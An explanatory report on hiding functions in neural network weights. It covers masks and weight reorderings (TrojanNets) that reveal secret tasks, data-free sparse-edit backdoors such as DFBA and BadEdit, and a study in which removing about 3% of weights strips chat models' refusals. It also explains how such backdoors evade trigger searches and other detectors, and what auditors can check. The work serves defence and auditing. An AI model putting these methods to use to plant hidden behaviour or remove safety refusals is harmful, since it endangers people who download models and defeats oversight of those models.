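# Harmful functions hidden in neural network weights by masks and sparse edits, and how to check a model for them

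## What it means to hide a function in a network's weights

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, that it learns from examples. A network with a hidden function can do something that never shows in ordinary use. The function may appear only when someone switches off or reorders certain weights, or when the input contains a particular phrase or image pattern. This matters because most people who use a network did not train it. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted over 1.8 million of them when Kellas, Li and colleagues studied it in *PickleBall* (2025). People who download a model often receive little besides its weights.

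### Neurons, layers and activations

The working part of a network is the neuron, which despite its name is a small sum. It takes in n numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with one further learned number (the bias, b), and passes the total through a simple fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f is ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result y is the neuron's activation. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer produces the network's output, such as a label for a picture or the next word of a text. The weights, which usually include the biases, stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input and exist only while the network runs.

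A neuron with n inputs has n + 1 learned numbers, so a layer of m such neurons has m(n + 1). AlexNet, an image classifier small by present standards, can have a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs each, or about 16.8 million numbers. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) examined one neuron in a model and found 2,048 numbers, 1,001 of them negative and 1,047 positive, all between −0.0258 and 0.0286.

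### Why the file does not read like program code

In ordinary code, a secret condition is written on a particular line, such as a comparison with a password, and a reviewer who finds that line can see what follows from it. A neural network has no such line. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, not the resulting behaviour. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to serve many purposes at once, so a behaviour isn't stored in one place and no weight has a single meaning.

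In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the same OpenAI team trained language models with the vast majority of the weights forced to zero, which let them trace some simple behaviours in full. One model closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using two neurons and one step that copies the earlier mark forward. This small circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task if the circuit's few connections are removed. Keeping models this easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, according to the paper.

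In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads or edits another network's weights directly, without training. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the raw weights of small networks. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), it named the video game that each of four networks had learned to play, with no list of candidates. The researchers also asked it which of two fine-tuned versions of a language model with 270 million weights was sycophantic. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data.) It failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but got all three pairs right when it could also look at the models' internal attention patterns on prompts it had written.

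How well a language model reads weights depends a good deal on the size of the network. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and did worse at 3,457. Hints also matter. In the video game test, the prompt labelled what each input stood for, which *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) treats as a reason for caution. The broadest test, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), gave five models up to 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The best reader, GPT-6.1-sol, averaged 0.93 out of 1 on ten reading tasks that forbade running the network. When the task was to repair a language model, no model came close to matching a conventionally trained fix.

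Researchers can now read the weights of small networks, but they still mostly cannot read those of the large models that people download. In either case, it is easier to work out what a network is for than whether it does anything else.

### One unit, two functions

A single neuron is enough to show how a function can hide. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and each with a weight of 1. Two further connections always carry the value 1, and their weights are −0.5 and −1. The unit fires when the total is above zero:

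x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 − 1 > 0

The total is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes AND. A mask specifies which weights to keep and which to set to zero. If a mask removes the −1 connection and keeps the other three, a single 1 is enough to bring the total above zero, so the unit computes OR.

| x₁ | x₂ | Total, all weights | Fires | Total, −1 masked | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
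| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | no | −0.5 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | no | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | 1.5 | yes |

The stored weights are the same in both cases, but the function is different. A tester who tried only the first and last rows would not notice. OR is also not the only function a mask can produce, so there is no reason to call it the "real" second function. The four weights allow 16 masks, which produce AND, OR, a copy of x₁, a copy of x₂, and a unit that never fires. A network with n weights allows 2ⁿ masks, so nobody can try them all on a network of useful size. OR is arguably as much in the mask as in the weights, and with only four weights that objection is hard to answer. In large networks, a secret mask or a secret reordering of the weights can bring out a whole second task, and how much of that task to attribute to the weights becomes a serious question.

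A sparse edit changes a very small share of a trained network's weights in the file itself. If someone overwrites the stored −1 with a 0, the unit computes OR for everyone who runs it. The file also no longer matches the original, whereas a mask supplied later leaves the file unchanged.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor, which many authors call a "trojan", is a planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. The trigger is the input pattern or condition that sets it off, and the payload is what the model then does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless example from the French institute Inria, in which language models with 1 and 8 billion weights continue English text in French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The sequence is the trigger and the change of language is the payload. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a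 visual example of a trigger, a square of white pixels that makes a classifier return the label an attacker wants. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users don't become suspicious.

A function hidden by a mask appears only when someone runs the weights with the mask applied, whereas an ordinary backdoor runs on the weights as delivered and activates when the input contains a trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by training the network on examples that contain the trigger, or by editing a few neurons after training. If the edits need no data from the network's original task, the result is called a data-free backdoor. Some edits use a dormant neuron, a unit that stays near zero on ordinary inputs and so has little effect until the trigger appears.

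### Stored bytes and loading code are other problems

News of "malware in AI models" usually concerns something else. Weights can serve as plain storage, for instance. Wang and colleagues put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte AlexNet at a cost of less than 1% in accuracy. Those bytes do nothing by themselves. A separate program on the victim's machine has to extract them and run them. A defender can destroy them without knowing whether they are there: Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, overwrote the least significant binary digits of the weights, after which an attacker recovered the stored bits no better than by tossing a coin, while accuracy changed by under 1%. (In this literature "payload" means the stored bytes. In work on backdoors it means the model's behaviour.)

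Malicious code can also sit in the file that loads the model. A file in the common pickle format is in effect a small program that the computer runs when it opens the file, and it can call almost any Python function. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories. Ali and Case (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026) monitored 145,000 models from three sites as they ran and found 41 that did something harmful, including one that gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The SafeTensors format prevents this because it stores only weight values.

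This report covers functions that the network itself computes. Saving a model in the SafeTensors format doesn't remove a backdoor of this kind, because the backdoor consists of weight values, which the file preserves. Overwriting the smallest digits of the weights presumably doesn't remove it either, since that is meant to leave the network's computation unchanged. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, also separates hidden functions from hidden code. Its *Poison AI Model* category covers changes to weights that alter behaviour, while *Embed Malware* covers code in the file. *Modify AI Model Architecture* includes a borderline case, in which an attacker adds an extra network to the model. The extra network can also act as a backdoor, but it changes the model's architecture, which an auditor can inspect separately from the weights.

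### Who hides, and who looks

Whoever trains a model has the most freedom to hide a function in it, because they control the data, the training procedure and the final weights. Suppliers of training data and rented training services can also interfere during training, according to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022). After training, someone can download a respected model, edit it and upload the copy, perhaps under a name similar to the original's. An intruder or insider can also alter the official copy. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists stolen credentials, staff with access to development systems, and tampering during packaging as ways this can happen.

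The difference between these people matters a lot to an auditor. A re-uploader or an intruder starts from an untouched model that may still exist, while a dishonest trainer may never have made a clean version.

The auditor's access varies as much. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means seeing all the weights, which allows a weight-level audit, an examination of the weights themselves with or without running the model. Someone who downloads a model has white-box access, and often nothing more. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors meant to fool this person, who cannot see the training process. Some auditors also have a reference model (a trusted copy of the original), clean data from the model's task, or the training record. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*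 (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the code, documentation and data behind a model.

Sources disagree on whether white-box access includes the training data. It typically doesn't in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), but NIST's definition of a white-box attacker includes it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tabulates the requirements of 17 published defences. Of these, 15 need clean data and only one works with black-box access, so someone who has only the weights can use at most two of the 17.

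### Measuring a backdoor and measuring a check

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. For a classifier f, a target label t and an operation A that adds the trigger to an input x with true label y, it is

Pr[ f(A(x)) = t ], over inputs with y ≠ t

Without the condition y ≠ t, a clean classifier that is always right would be counted as successfully attacked on a tenth of inputs if there were ten equally common labels. For language models, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, measures the share of harmless prompts that produce the target text once the trigger is added. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, Pr[ f(x) = y ]. Choudhary and colleagues require that it fall by no more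 than a constant small enough for the user not to notice.

A check's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold for flagging a model usually lowers both. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 18,000 false alarms across 1.8 million clean models.

A check's false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. This differs from the share of its alarms that are false, which also depends on how rare bad models are. Ali and Case give the second figure when they report that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier malware detector were harmless. Suppose 41 models in 145,000 are bad, as in their own scan, and a check catches all 41 with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 1,450 clean models, so about 97% of its alarms are false.

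### Stealth against whom

How well a backdoor hides depends on who is looking for it and what method they use, so attack success and clean accuracy do not measure it. Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. One attack, WaNet, warps a picture too slightly for people to see, but the triggered pictures stand out clearly in the network's activations. Another attack does not stand out in the activations, but it uses a patch that a person can spot. Defences that examine the weights did well against both kinds of attack, because the attacks had left a few conspicuous neurons. Weights do not always reveal a backdoor, however. Xu and Koffas then designed an attack to be harder to detect in the weights, and it withstood defences better than any of the 12.

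A claim of stealth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which auditor it applies to. Choudhary and colleagues observe that most published claims hold against particular named defences, and a new defence can invalidate them. The strongest claim, undetectability, means that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. But it assumes that the auditor lacks a trusted copy of the exact original model. An auditor who has one can find any edit by comparing the two files number by number, without having to recognise what the edit does.

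## Functions that appear when weights are masked or reordered

A mask over four weights can turn an AND unit into an OR unit, and a mask over millions of weights can make a useless network recognise photographs, even if the weights are random. The random case shows how much a mask can do by itself, because nobody can have hidden anything in randomly generated weights.

### Random networks that contain good ones

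An untrained network has random weights and gets about 10% right on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which is no better than guessing. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) looked for a mask that would raise accuracy without training the weights. They trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up large, and kept only the weights at those positions in the untrained original. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. It reached 80% when they favoured weights whose sign had not changed during training, and 86% when they also replaced each random weight with a constant of the same sign.

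They called these masks supermasks, then trained the masks directly while keeping the weights frozen. When they also rescaled the surviving weights, the best masked networks scored 98.0% on MNIST and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The same networks with normally trained weights scored 97.7% and 78.3%.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a much harder photograph collection. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30% in each layer, and trained only the scores. Their largest network, a Wide ResNet-50, had 69 million weights. When the weights had a fixed size and random signs, the masked network kept 20.6 million of them and classified 73.3% of the pictures correctly, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. With normally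 distributed random weights, it classified 67.95% correctly. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as S grows. Two of their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where there are the most possible masks. A wider random network also gave better accuracy even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from having more masks to choose from.

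The effect isn't limited to pictures. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, used a single random weight matrix for all the layers of a translation model and gave each layer its own mask. When they added a ready-trained table of word representations, the model reached 98% of a small trained model's BLEU score on one translation test and 92% of a larger model's on another. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations.)

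### How much larger the random network has to be

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large enough random network already contains a good subnetwork. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their proof covers any target network with l layers of d neurons each, ReLU activations and bounded weights. With high probability, a random network with 2l layers and enough width contains a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε on every input of length at most 1. The mask removes individual weights and keeps as many as the target has, up to a constant factor.

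The proof requires a very wide network because it needs a random weight within ε of each target weight, and finding one takes about 1/ε random draws. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) puts the resulting width at about d⁵l²/ε² and shows that a much narrower network is enough if several random weights can add up to each target weight.

Suppose the target weight is 0.25 and the random numbers are 0.81, −0.34, 0.46, −0.67 and 0.12. The closest single number is 0.12, which misses by 0.13. But 0.81 − 0.67 + 0.12 = 0.26, which misses by only 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each further number doubles the count, so the number of draws needed grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. With δ as the probability of failure and C as a constant, Pensia and colleagues proved that a width of

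C · d · log( dl / min{ε, δ} )

is sufficient, again with 2l layers. For a two-layer target 500 neurons wide, if one ignores constants and the dependence on ε, the older bound asks for a random network 250 billion times wider than the target. The newer one asks for about ten times.

Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single random network works for every target of the given size at once, with only the mask changing between targets.

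They also showed that the logarithm cannot be avoided in networks of constant depth. A random network with N weights has 2^N masks, and each mask gives one function. Approximating every linear function with d inputs and d outputs therefore requires at least as many masks as there are distinguishable targets. Describing one target means writing down d² numbers to a precision of ε, which takes about d² log₂(1/ε) bits. A mask has N bits, so N must be at least of that order, which is why the random network needs extra weights.

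Pensia and colleagues rebuilt a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights by choosing subsets of 3,725,871 random coefficients, about nine for each weight. Accuracy stayed at 97.19%. Choosing the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. *Double-Scoring* (2026) reported that the error of masked networks shrinks as the networks get larger, about as fast as this theory predicts and often faster.

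Newer theorems bring the result closer to the models people actually download:

- Stored weights have limited precision. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) proved that a masked random network with such weights can reproduce a target exactly. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, covered exact and approximate copies in one theorem and made the probability of failure exponentially small.
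- Language models rely on attention, the step that relates each word to the others. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved that random attention with H heads and input dimension d is sufficient if its hidden dimension is of order d log(Hd^{3/2}). They extended this to whole transformers, but only ones without normalisation layers, which practical language models have.

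The hidden layer must be much larger if the mask can remove only whole neurons rather than single weights. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied masks that approximate a single ReLU neuron with d inputs and no bias to within an error ε. Removing single weights needs a hidden layer of order d log(d/ε) neurons. If the mask can remove only whole neurons and their output weights are fixed, the layer needs at least order d/ε neurons, which is exponentially more in terms of the precision. Each remaining neuron bends the output at a different place, and other neurons have to cancel every bend that the target lacks.

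### Where the function is

A mask that may keep any half of one million weights is one choice out of C(1,000,000, 500,000). The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 999,990, so the mask takes nearly one million bits to write down. For a mask that keeps a share p of n weights, the count is about

n · [ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ]

For the Wide ResNet-50 above, with n = 69 million and p = 0.3, this comes to about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The random weights need almost no storage because a program can regenerate them from a seed, the short number that starts a random number generator.

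When random weights are generated from a seed, it is fairly easy to tell where the function is, because someone can choose the seed before anyone has decided what the network is for. The weights then hold no information about the task, so everything the masked network has learned about photographs must come from the mask. The mask is like a program that runs on the random weights.

Engineers already use masks in this way. Zhou and colleagues noted that one need only store a supermask and a seed. *Sparse Random Networks for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2022) uses this idea in a training system whose finished model is a seed plus a mask of less than one bit per weight. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, stores a network as a seed and a short list of trained numbers, from which a program regenerates all the weights. This method uses no mask, but it also puts almost nothing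 specific to the task in the part that looks like a neural network.

Running the function requires both the mask and the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that their masks are fitted to one particular set of random weights. But only the mask depends on the task. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses a single random network for thousands of tasks, each with its own mask, so it would be odd to attribute all of those functions to the unchanging weights.

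Pensia and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide random network contains an approximation of every network of a given size, including any harmful ones. Practically every large random network therefore contains a harmful function, so the presence of one is no reason to worry about a particular network. A random network also saves a wrongdoer little work, because finding a good mask takes examples of the task and, according to *Supermasks in Superposition*, about as much computation as ordinary training. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient method can guarantee finding the best mask in every case.

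A better test is to compare how much information someone has to add to bring the function out with the length of a description of the function itself. If the two are about equal, the added information supplied the function, but if much less was added, the weights must already have held most of it.

### A carrier trained to hold a second network

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, trained one set of weights to perform two tasks. As delivered, the network performs a public task. When a secret key reorders the weights within each layer, they form another network that performs a secret task. They call this a TrojanNet. No input to the public network can trigger the secret task, unlike with a backdoor.

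One possible use is industrial espionage. An employee could hide a company's private model inside a harmless one that the company is about to publish, and an accomplice with the key could recover the private model from the public download.

Guo and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, and four data sets: CIFAR-10, the related 100-class CIFAR-100, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They tried every pair of tasks and then all four together, using a different ordering of the same weights for each task.

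| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per task | 94.45% | 75.14% | 97.94% | 97.61% |
| All four tasks in one network | 93.83% | 74.89% | 97.73% | 97.52% |

Sharing the weights lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on any task, so an auditor who measures clean accuracy on the public task would see almost nothing unusual. In another test, one network learned the same task under ten orderings of its weights, and average accuracy fell by only 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. A network of this size evidently has a lot of spare capacity.

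The key is a few hundred bits long, and Guo and colleagues note that it could be a password that a person remembers. A few hundred bits are too few to describe a classifier with millions of weights. The key only selects an ordering of the weights, and training has set the weights so that this ordering produces the second network. If the secret task is harmful, it is reasonable to call the carrier network itself harmful, which would not be reasonable for a random network with a long mask.

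Later work hides networks in networks for other purposes, mostly secret communication:

- In *Towards Deep Network Steganography* (2023), someone with the right key recovers the secret network from the carrier without any loss.
- *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) disguises a network that reads hidden messages as one that does an ordinary task.
- The carrier in *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024) removes noise from images. It conceals two networks, one for hiding pictures inside other pictures and one for getting them back.

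### How hard a TrojanNet is to detect

Guo and colleagues claim that detection is computationally infeasible, even for an inspector who has all the weights and knows both the secret task and exactly how the hiding method works, but lacks the key. The inspector must decide whether some reordering of the weights brings the error on the secret task below a threshold L. Guo and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed reordering is easy to check but nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

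The proof for numerical predictions turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and m clauses of three terms each, and a solution makes exactly one term true in every clause. The network is a weighted sum with k weights of +1 (true) and n − k weights of −1 (false), so reordering the weights changes which variables are true. Each clause becomes one test input, with +1 where a variable appears, −1 where its negation appears and 0 elsewhere. Each true term then adds 1 to the output and each false term subtracts 1, so the output is −1 when exactly one term is true, and −3, 1 or 3 otherwise. The correct answer for every input is set to −1, so a single wrong clause raises the average absolute error to at least 2/m. A reordering with an error below 2/m therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution with k true variables, and trying every k from 0 to n shows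 whether the puzzle has any solution.

The theorem is correct but too weak to support the claim. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which here are specially built linear models, so the carriers this method produces may not be hard to recognise. The theorem also covers only the search for a good reordering, and the weights or the file might show other signs of a hidden function.

Guo and colleagues found that a harmless network can appear to hide a second function. They took networks trained on one task alone and reordered their weights to resemble, as closely as possible, those of a separate network trained on another task. A CIFAR-100 network reordered this way scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, while a comparable carrier trained for both tasks scored 92.84%. An inspector who set the threshold at 90% accuracy would therefore wrongly flag the harmless network. Every other pair of tasks they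 tried gave similar results.

A freely chosen reordering of weights, like a freely chosen mask, can hold enough information to encode a network of its own. One ResNet-50 layer of 36,864 weights can be reordered in about 10^152,336 ways, so specifying one reordering takes about 506,000 bits. Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024) proved more generally, in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, that networks trained only by rearranging their weights can approximate any function in a broad class. The existence of a reordering that performs a task well is therefore not evidence that someone hid that function in the weights. A reordering that performs well and comes from a short key would be evidence, but the theorem does not address that case.

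If the short key is a memorable password, an inspector with the knowledge the paper assumes can try likely passwords, since each guess only requires running the reordered network on some labelled examples. A random key of a few hundred bits would be impractical to guess.

A carrier's file can also reveal that it holds extra tasks. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which stores averages of the activations, and these averages differ from one ordering to another. The carriers in the main experiments stored a separate set of averages for each key, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector could discover the extra tasks this way. Finding no extra sets does not rule out hidden tasks, because they also built carriers with a kind of normalisation that stores no averages. Pairs of tasks still worked almost as well as before, but with all four tasks, CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped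 from 93.35% to 90.04%.

### Ordinary trained models

Most downloaded models have learned a great deal from general training, unlike random networks or models trained to carry a hidden function, and a mask can change how they use that learning. For example, *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts a trained model that handles both images and text by learning a mask over its frozen weights. The weights and the mask both contribute to the resulting behaviour, and there is probably no exact way to separate their contributions.

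Safety behaviour has attracted the most attention. In 2024 Wei and colleagues reported that refusals of harmful requests in the chat models they studied depended on about 3% of the weights. Removing those weights made the models refuse far less often but left their general ability largely intact. This suggests that the models learned the harmful knowledge in ordinary training and that safety training only suppressed it. If so, the function that appears was already in the weights, although nobody hid it there. Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could still undo the refusals even when the important weights were frozen.

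Later work suggests caution about assuming that such weights store a behaviour. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes single weights whose removal is catastrophic for a language model as a whole. One weight can't contain all of a model's ability, so this shows that a behaviour can depend on a few weights without being stored in them. The changes that fine-tuning makes seem to be less fragile, since freezing the 1,000 largest positions in what fine-tuning had learned did not measurably change performance. These tests concerned general performance, so they don't show how refusals are stored.

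A model's refusals give an auditor evidence about the weights as delivered, but little about how the model will behave after someone removes some of them. Even routine pruning by the user can activate a backdoor that an attacker has prepared.

### What an auditor should look for

If someone downloads a model with a secret mask or ordering and runs the weights exactly as stored, using loading code from a trusted source, they get only the public function. The hidden function can run on their machine only if something supplies the mask or key and applies it.

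A free mask is hard to overlook because it takes up roughly one bit per weight, or up to 875 megabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. It may be stored as a separate file, as an extra array beside the weights, or under a harmless name such as a compression setting. Legitimate pruned models also come with masks, so it helps to run the model with and without the mask and compare its behavior. A mask that follows a simple rule can take up much less space, since a few lines of code may be enough to generate it.

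A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and could be anywhere, including in a message the auditor never sees. The code that uses the key is easier to find. Loading a model normally means copying each stored number to its place, so an auditor should question code that shuffles weights within a layer, multiplies them by zeros and ones, or overwrites them with random numbers drawn from a fixed seed. An auditor should also question a small file of numbers from which a program generates a whole network, because the weights to inspect do not exist until that program runs.

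By contrast, a company that checks models before sending them out may find only weights in the package, because the accomplice outside has the key and will run the code elsewhere. The company can still look for surplus normalisation data and examine the training code and records, where a second task should appear as a second data set and a second term in the training loss.

Putting the neurons in a new random order before publishing the model can also disturb the order the key relies on. The neurons inside a network can change places without affecting the output, as long as the next layer's weights are moved to match. The public function would stay the same, but a key made for the old order should then produce only a scrambled network.

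## Backdoors made by editing a few weights

Unlike a TrojanNet, a backdoor made by a sparse edit needs no key and works in the model file as delivered. An attacker needs write access to the finished model but doesn't need to take part in its training, so an intruder, an insider or someone who re-uploads the model could add one.

### Why a small change can be enough

Training usually leaves a network with some units that ordinary inputs hardly use. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, measured how little these units matter in language models. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. The researchers, all of them at Microsoft, switched off chosen neurons in one layer and compared the probabilities before (p) and after (q) using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

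KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

With 128 neurons turned off, the mean divergence stayed below 0.001 in models with 8 billion and 27 billion weights. By Pinsker's inequality, at most √(0.001/2), or about 2.2%, of the probability then moves from some tokens to others on average.

An attacker who rewrites only neurons like these removes little of what the model could already do. The edit makes a neuron respond to the trigger and push the model's output toward the payload. On ordinary inputs the neuron stays near zero, much as the AND unit did when only one of its inputs was on, so it adds almost nothing to the output. An accuracy test without the trigger will therefore show very little sign of the edit.

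However, a few neurons have to outweigh thousands of others when the trigger appears, so their outgoing weights tend to be large, which also magnifies any slight response to ordinary inputs. In an early version of one edit to the 8-billion-weight model, the mean divergence on ordinary inputs reached 2.8. Further optimisation of the same few neurons reduced it to 0.002.

### Image classifiers, 2020 to 2024

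The first targets were image classifiers. Dumford and Scheirer edited the classifiers' weights directly in 2020, and Hong, Carlini and Kurakin developed the approach in 2022. Their paper, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, used clean pictures to guide the changes and reported success rates above 96% on four data sets. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on a small digit classifier, using 10,000 training pictures. It succeeded on 94.59% of triggered pictures, and clean accuracy fell from 96.49% to 95.29%.

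Also in 2022, Qi and colleagues introduced subnet replacement. They trained a small network to recognise a trigger and substituted it for a narrow strip of the target network. The attacker needs some pictures and must know the target's architecture, but not its weight values, and so can prepare the strip before seeing the particular model. The target loses whatever the old strip contributed, which slightly lowers its accuracy.

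Lv and colleagues (2023) used unrelated substitute pictures instead of data from the original task. But they fine-tuned the network on those pictures, so their method was not a sparse edit. It was also slower than what came next. Cao and colleagues report that it took over 5 minutes for a ResNet-18 and over 50 minutes for a larger classifier, VGG16, on ImageNet.

Cao and colleagues' own attack, DFBA, uses no pictures and takes less than a second without a graphics processor. It changes one neuron (or one filter, in a convolutional network) in each layer except the last, along with that neuron's connections to the output. The smallest classifier they tested has 25,450 learned numbers, and the attack can change at most 795 of them, or 3.1%. The share is far smaller in a large network.

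DFBA succeeded on 100% of triggered pictures in all ten combinations of model and data set. The loss of clean accuracy ranged from 0.02 percentage points on handwritten digits to 2.68 on ImageNet, where a ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 77.38% to 74.70%. Cao and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet losses are larger because they chose the neurons at random. The larger losses seem to result from having no data, since an attacker who cannot run ordinary pictures through the network cannot tell which neurons those pictures leave inactive.

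Because a small patch can sometimes fool a clean classifier too, Cao and colleagues tested how much of the backdoor's success came from the edit. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels worked every time on the edited digit classifier, while the best patch of that size they could find for an unedited one worked 9.84% of the time.

### What DFBA's theorems assume

Cao and colleagues say that several defences provably cannot detect or remove their backdoor. In their proofs, they compare the backdoored network with a pruned version, which lacks the edited neurons and therefore has no backdoor.

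Suppose the trigger occupies a set Γ of positions in the input. Let δₙ be the trigger's value at position n, xₙ the input's value there, and wₙ the weight that the first edited neuron gives to that position. The backdoor stays inactive on an input x if

Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| ≥ λ, summed over the positions n in Γ

where λ is a fixed threshold. The input, in other words, has to differ enough from the trigger. Every edited neuron then outputs exactly zero, so the backdoored network and its pruned version give the same answer. Three results follow for a defender whose inputs all meet this condition:

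- If a detector uses only the network's outputs on those inputs, it reaches the same verdict on the backdoored network as on the pruned one.
- The same holds for a detector that uses only gradients, meaning how fast the output changes as each input value changes.
- Fine-tuning on those inputs leaves the edited neurons' weights as they were, because the training error does not depend on neurons that output zero.

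The condition itself is realistic. If input values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and every |wₙ| were at least α, the chance that a random input activates the backdoor would be at most

(2λ/α)ᵉ / e!

for a trigger with e positions. With e = 16 and λ = α = 1, this is about 3 in a billion. Real pictures are not like that, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the corner of a scanned digit is nearly always black. The test results are better evidence. Across the ten combinations, only one of 185,260 clean test inputs activated the backdoor.

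The theorems' limits matter more to an auditor than what they prove. The theorems do not cover detectors that read the weights, and they stop applying if a search for triggers reaches an input close to the real one. The second result helps explain why reaching such an input is hard. While the edited neurons output zero, the gradient provides no information about which direction to search. Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-search method, caught none of five digit classifiers with DFBA backdoors. According to Cao and colleagues, it catches all the backdoors made by Hong's method.

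The result on fine-tuning assumes that the weights change only in response to the training error. Many training set-ups also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. This would change the edited neurons but might not disable them.

The proofs also don't cover pruning, and Cao and colleagues used altered versions of the attack against it. They altered the attack again to defeat a simple check that counts the zeros among the weights. That version still succeeded every time with less than 1% loss of performance, but they acknowledge that it gives up the theoretical guarantees. Choudhary and colleagues make a much broader claim for their Sparse Backdoor attack, which is meant to withstand any efficient inspection of the weights.

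### From editing facts to editing behaviour

Methods for making sparse edits to language models came from research on correcting facts. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used one such method to make GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, state a chosen falsehood. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

*BadEdit* (2024) used fact editing to plant backdoors. Li and colleagues needed only 15 examples and reported success rates of up to 100% with little effect on ordinary performance. Such edits are sparse only in the sense that they are confined to a few layers. Within a layer, this family of methods adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix W, giving W + uvᵀ, which takes few numbers to describe but can alter every weight in the matrix.

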